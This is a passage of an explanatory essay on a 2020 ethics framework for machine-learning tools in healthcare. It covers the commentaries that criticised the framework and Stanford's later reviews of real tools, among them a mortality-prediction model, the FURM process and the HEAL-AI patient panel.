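The first caveat allows assessors to add any of these concerns, and Char and colleagues already cite the study of the spending program. They also ask whether benefits and harms fall fairly on different groups. But their question about bias focuses on the training data, and the spending data may have been accurate. The mistake was to treat spending as a measure of need. An assessor who checked only whether the data included enough Black patients could have approved the program. It would be better to ask what the tool predicts and which patients that measure would make look healthier than they are.

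McLennan and colleagues go too far when they write that algorithms will perpetuate disparities unless society addresses the underlying inequities. A hospital that ranked people by their number of chronic conditions would have treated the two patients in the example alike, without any change in the wider society. The company did adjust its calculation after the study, but when the commentaries appeared, nobody knew how the program had affected care across the hospitals that used it. Even though assessors can't make access to health care equal, they can reject a tool that rates patients as healthier because they have poor access to care.

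### Patients and their relationships

In *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020) argue that Char and colleagues overemphasise technical design and neglect core ethical questions. They see little ethical debate about whether to maximise accuracy, evaluation and oversight at reasonable cost. In their view, everyone should pursue these goals, and the main difficulty is finding a feasible way to do so.

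This leaves out the value judgment people must make in choosing a cut-off, even when they all want an accurate test. People who agree on a "reasonable cost" may also disagree about who pays.

Findley and colleagues have a stronger case about the article's balance. Char and colleagues discuss test characteristics at length, but in their account of the stages they never ask whether a clinic should tell patients that software made the diagnosis, or whether a patient may insist on a doctor. They mention patients' autonomy mainly as a reason for developers to declare what a tool is for.

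Another commentary proposed relational questions for each stage of the pipeline. With a mortality prediction, an assessor might ask whether the doctor will discuss the score with the family or act on it without telling them. Even an accurate tool that performs equally well for every group can damage a family's trust if relatives learn later that a score influenced the doctor's advice. The first caveat is a sufficient answer, since an assessor can add questions about consent and trust to the existing stages without changing the pipeline's structure.

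### Single tools and the health system

Gerhards, Weber and colleagues (2020) state their objection in the title of their commentary, *Machine Learning Healthcare Applications (ML-HCAs) Are No Stand-Alone Systems but Part of an Ecosystem*. They call for a broader ethical approach and for health technology assessment, in which a health system studies the medical, economic and social effects of a technology, often to decide whether to pay for it.

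An assessment of a single tool can miss the combined load that several clinics place on a shared department. Suppose the two clinics with the eye system each test 10,000 patients at the trial cut-off and send everyone with a positive or unusable result to the same eye department. The first clinic refers 2,781 people and the second refers 1,658, for a total of 4,439, only about half of whom have the disease. Each clinic might reasonably find its own referrals acceptable, even if the department cannot see everyone and patients who need treatment wait too long.

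Char and colleagues do consider some effects beyond the tool itself, such as the demands on clinicians' attention and the gap in access between large and small practices. But their own premise supports the objection, since they describe wicked problems as part of systems with related problems. In their reply, they mention the "learning healthcare system", which combines care with research, as one future that depends on machine learning. In such a system, one tool's advice would change how doctors treat patients, and the records of that treatment could become training data for the next tool.

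The first caveat does not resolve this objection. Extra questions about the eye system would help each clinic understand its own referrals, but neither clinic controls the department's capacity or the other's cut-off. Someone responsible for the whole area, such as a regional health authority or an insurer, would have to add up the effects.

### Bringing ethicists into development

The second caveat leaves open who should be responsible for what. In *It is Time for Bioethicists to Enter the Arena of Machine Learning*, Hardt and Chin (2020) argue that bioethicists should join the teams that develop the tools. They had some stake in the debate, because Char and colleagues had cited a 2018 paper on fairness and health equity that Hardt and Chin both co-wrote when criticising computer scientists for focusing too narrowly on fairness.

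Hardt and Chin cite several technical methods for making a model's predictions fairer. Before using one, a team has to decide what fairness means, which relates to Lewis's point about formal rules. If the team wants equal sensitivity for two groups, it may have to accept that positive results are less reliable in one of them. A bioethicist can ask which error would hurt those patients more while the team is still deciding, but after the tool is finished may only be able to record the decision.

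Working so closely with developers is risky because an ethicist on a company's payroll may find it hard to oppose a product the company wants to sell. A hospital that buys a finished tool cannot add an ethicist to the team that built it, but it can ask the seller whether one took part, what that person objected to, and what the developers changed as a result.

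## How the framework has been used to assess real tools

The pipeline chart gives an assessor many questions but doesn't specify whom to ask or which answers should cause concern. Danton Char's group at Stanford has since built a procedure around the chart, adding interviews and a way of interpreting them. Char names the 2020 article and a 2018 paper as part of the group's rubric in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, a set of slides on the US National Institutes of Health website.

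### From questions to interviews

The assessors first identify the groups the tool affects from how its makers are designing it and where the hospital will use it. They find out what each group values and wants from the tool. Then they ask people how they made each decision that shapes it, or how they would want others to make it. Char calls a disagreement between groups a values-collision, and expects ethical problems to emerge there more than anywhere else. Many of these problems resemble ones ethicists have already studied, so the assessors can often draw on earlier work, though some collisions may be new.

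With the eye system, for instance, an assessor could ask who wants a stricter cut-off. A patient who loses a day's pay for every specialist appointment may want fewer false alarms, while a doctor who has seen a patient go blind may accept many more. If they disagree, the engineers shouldn't set the cut-off alone.

The pipeline helps by giving interviewers a set of decisions to ask about. Without it, the interviews might cover only the decisions people happened to think of.

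Agreement is harder to interpret. The developers and buyers of the program that treated health spending as medical need could all have thought that predicted cost was a sensible target, and the patients it harmed had no way to notice. An assessor who looked only for collisions might have approved it. Some collisions will also be misunderstandings that a clearer explanation resolves. The interviews therefore can't replace the questions in the chart.

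### A model that predicts death

The group's main case concerns advance care planning, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Researchers at Stanford built a model that predicts mortality so clinicians would know which patients might need this conversation soon. Cagliero and co-authors, including Char and Feudtner, published an ethical assessment of the tool in 2023.

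They interviewed 17 people: designers of the model, clinicians who used it, administrators and patients. The interviews followed a loose script, and the researchers drew their themes from the transcripts instead of fixing a list beforehand. They found five values-collisions:

- how the prediction should enter the work of end-of-life care
- who should receive it
- how to trade its benefits against its harms
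- whether the design team has a fiduciary relationship with patients and clinicians, meaning a duty to put their interests first
- whether and how to protect early research on the tool from outside pressure, such as news coverage, before the research is complete

Char reports that patients, clinicians and designers disagreed over who should get the prediction. Patients and designers also disagreed over what to do when the prediction is right but the conversation would be inappropriate. A more accurate prediction would not help if, for example, a patient had already settled everything with their family or did not want to discuss death with a stranger.

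One interviewee, apparently a member of the design team, recalled a request to predict which patients had 24 hours or less to live. The people who asked wanted to keep those patients under observation without formally admitting them, because "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death". The interviewee found this sickening.

If a hospital admitted 1,000 patients and 30 of them died, its death rate would be 3%. If it had kept ten of the dying patients under observation instead of admitting them, it would have recorded 20 deaths among 990 admissions, or about 2%, although nobody would have lived any longer. Char does not report that anyone acted on the request, which came to light through interviews with the people involved. Still, it makes the 2020 article's warning about unintended uses much more concrete.

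After the assessment, the design team set three priorities. They would look at other ways of fitting the prediction into clinical work, make clear that they had evaluated it only for identifying who needs advance care planning and not for other purposes related to mortality, and shield the research from scrutiny until they had finished studying the tool's effects.

Stating the purpose should help keep clinicians from misusing the score by mistake, but it would do little to stop a manager who understands the purpose and wants a lower death count. To prevent deliberate misuse, the hospital would have to control who can see the score, which the interviewees disagreed about.

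Shielding the research is the most debatable priority. Early publicity can distort a study, and a tool may look bad before anyone knows whether it works. But in their 2020 article, Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner cited several failures that journalists had exposed, and they asked developers to open their tools to audit. A hospital could keep interim results private and still publish the study plan, with an independent committee watching for harm. None of the three priorities settles whether the designers owe patients a fiduciary duty.

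The seventeen interviews covered four groups, an average of about four people per group, all connected with one health system. That is enough to find disagreements but not to learn how common each view is. Among the study's authors, Char and Feudtner had co-written the framework, and Nigam Shah had co-written the 2018 paper on the mortality model. These ties probably made it easier to get candid interviews, but they also gave the authors reasons to find the exercise worthwhile.

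A list of priorities does not show that patients were better off. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner caution in their 2020 article that identifying a concern does not resolve it. Char treats it as an open question whether the recommendations lead to action and whether they help design teams, health systems or patients.

### A tool without a clear use

The group had a different difficulty with an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Stanford Health Care had no specialist response team for the condition, so no department was responsible for how the hospital managed it or had performance targets to meet. Problems varied among clinicians, and the interviews suggested that AI had no clear use or immediate value in managing the condition there.

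This result is useful, even though it involves no values-collision. People can't disagree about who should receive an alert until someone has proposed one. The first question under conception, what the tool is for, was the one that mattered, and the answer had little to do with how well software can find clots. An assessor who gets a vague answer at that stage can skip the remaining interviews.

### Stanford's review process

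Stanford Health Care now assesses every new AI tool before adopting it, according to its *Enhancing Patient Care With AI*. It calls the process FURM, for Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe three stages in *Standing on FURM ground*, which cover whether the tool is worth having, how to install it, and how to measure its effects. The first stage includes an ethics review, a financial projection, and a simulation of how useful the tool would be given the staff available. Callahan, Char and their colleagues write that the ethics review follows the pipeline framework, so its process varies with the tool's stage of development.

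The interviews cover seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and autonomy. This is a little surprising, because the 2020 article criticised frameworks that start from principles without first searching for problems. The example questions are concrete, however, and include who will answer for the tool's performance, whether staff can switch it off, and what patients should be told about it. The reviewers still look for values-collisions.

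Callahan and colleagues report the first six assessments.

| Tool | Patients a year | One ethical concern | Advanced to implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Meant to find missed cases in non-white and non-male patients, but most patients screened would be white | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Unclear who would act on the scores | No |
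| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | May favour patients who already seek more care | No |
| Finding a type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | Other patients might have less access to heart tracings | No |
| Improving hospital documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Patients' own costs could rise | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis that develops in hospital | about 2,700 | No testing in a clinical setting | No |

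Ethical concerns do not seem to have decided any of these cases. Callahan and colleagues attribute three of the four refusals to money or scale, and give no reason for the fourth, the calcium tool. The heart attack tool would help few patients for its cost, the cancer tool needed full-time nurses, and the sepsis tool's missed cases would cost too much relative to its benefits. The leadership committee tended to favour tools that would help many patients and cover their costs, provided that staff could monitor the ethical concerns or fix them by changing how the tools were used.

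Callahan and colleagues also published the full report on peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The report is a cautionary example. The ethics reviewers had interviewed only the design leads, and they acknowledged that they had assessed no values-collision apart from unintended uses. They found that nobody had defined what safety testing would mean for this tool, and that it was unclear who would audit it. The overall recommendation was still to start planning the tool's deployment and evaluation.

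In the same report's financial pages, a significant part of the projected margin came from testing patients whom the model flagged but who turned out not to have the disease, and projected profit rose if the model flagged more people. The analysts noted that insurers might object. The ethics pages include warnings about higher costs and extra procedures but no mention that the hospital would earn money from false alarms. This financial incentive is a conflict of interest in the 2020 article's sense. An assessor should read the financial projection before starting the interviews.

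The simulation does better, and partly addresses the commentators' complaint that the framework treats each tool in isolation. If the specialist could see only two patients a day, increasing the number nurses could follow up beyond about three made almost no difference. A better model or more nurses would not have helped much without more specialist time.

### More patients and faster reviews

Char and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, created the ethics part of FURM, according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*. They now direct a lab, HEAL-AI, that does these reviews. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes a procedure that a small team without deep technical knowledge should be able to finish in 30 days. The team interviews eight to ten people for each tool, drawn from its proposers, its future users and patients. It also holds focus groups with a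 standing panel of patients. The panel and a group of AI ethics experts review the draft report before it goes to the hospital committee that makes the decision.

This is about half the number of interviews in the advance care planning study, so the patient panel has to make up some of the lost breadth. It has 14 members, who receive training in AI and meet in monthly focus groups, according to Stanford Health Policy's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*. The lab asks them questions such as how a predictive tool should balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missed cases. It treats that choice as a question about what patients want, which seems right to me, although the 2020 article's emphasis on expertise might have kept patients out of the decision.

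In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) judged that, after a year, patients had given useful advice without delaying the reviews. Two of the four authors sit on the panel, so this is a self-assessment. Volunteers with AI training may also come to think differently from a patient who has never heard of the tool.

The lab has taken up the question of whether to tell patients about a tool at all, which the 2020 article largely neglected. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) describes a framework by Mello and colleagues for deciding whether a hospital should ask for consent, simply inform patients, or do neither. Their recommendations are based partly on interviews with patients.

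**Generative models.** When the hospital wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, Callahan and colleagues reviewed only the ethics, skipping the financial projection and the simulation so that a pilot could begin. HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers sample reports on three more tools: one helps radiologists write their reports, another drafts notes from clinic visits, and the third estimates the chance of overturning an insurer's refusal to pay and drafts the appeal. An assessor of the third tool would want to know what happens to patients whose appeals the model gives a low chance of success.

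Some of the chart's questions are harder to answer for generative AI tools. A hospital that uses GPT-4 cannot inspect the training data as it might inspect the records used to train a local mortality model. The interviews are less affected, since clinicians and patients can still say what they expect from a drafted message and who should check it. Char lists evaluating generative AI among the method's unsolved problems.

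Other hospitals can copy only part of the procedure so far. HEAL-AI provides a template for analysing transcripts and a sheet for tracking interviews, but its interview guides and detailed protocol are still "coming soon". A $1 million award from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute is paying for a playbook and software called FairFlow, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. FairFlow simulates what happens after a model makes its recommendation, for example when some patients can't easily come back for the extra care it suggests. The simulation would reveal some of the unfairness that comparing accuracy between groups misses.

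### Use outside Stanford

Independent applications of the framework are hard to find. All the assessments described above come from Stanford, and Char took part in the research or directs the lab that produced them. It remains unknown whether the method works in a small hospital without a bioethics department, or with assessors who did not help design it.

Two reviews found the article and considered it relevant to their subjects, but neither used it to assess a tool. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* includes it among 14 frameworks and lists its audience as developers, investigators, clinicians and policymakers, but not patients. Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023), in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, selected it as one of 30 relevant records after screening more than 10,000.

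*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, an outside proposal for testing custom language models, describes the FURM process as comprehensive but criticizes it for having no specific performance test to show whether a model is fit for use. That is a fair criticism of FURM's final decision, although such a test would not settle a dispute about who should see a prediction.

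Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) independently assessed the advance care planning study in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*. They searched for practical work on values in health care AI and found 819 publications, of which only nine qualified. They describe the Stanford study as one of two that used methods from value-sensitive design. Swirsky and colleagues had complained in 2020 that the pipeline framework overlooked that tradition, so adding interviews seems to have brought the framework closer to what they wanted. Long and colleagues also found that the nine studies paid little attention to organisational and societal values, such as equity and justice.

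The closest thing to an outside test of the framework is a 2026 paper on the same kind of tool, *The Death of Medicine as an Art of Humanity*. In it, Brake, Newton-Mari and colleagues studied what health care providers in British Columbia thought about using mortality predictions in end-of-life care. The paper cites both the 2020 article and the Stanford study, but organises its findings differently, by effects on individuals, professions, organisations and society. Because it focused only on providers, it could not have looked for conflicts between clinicians, designers and patients.
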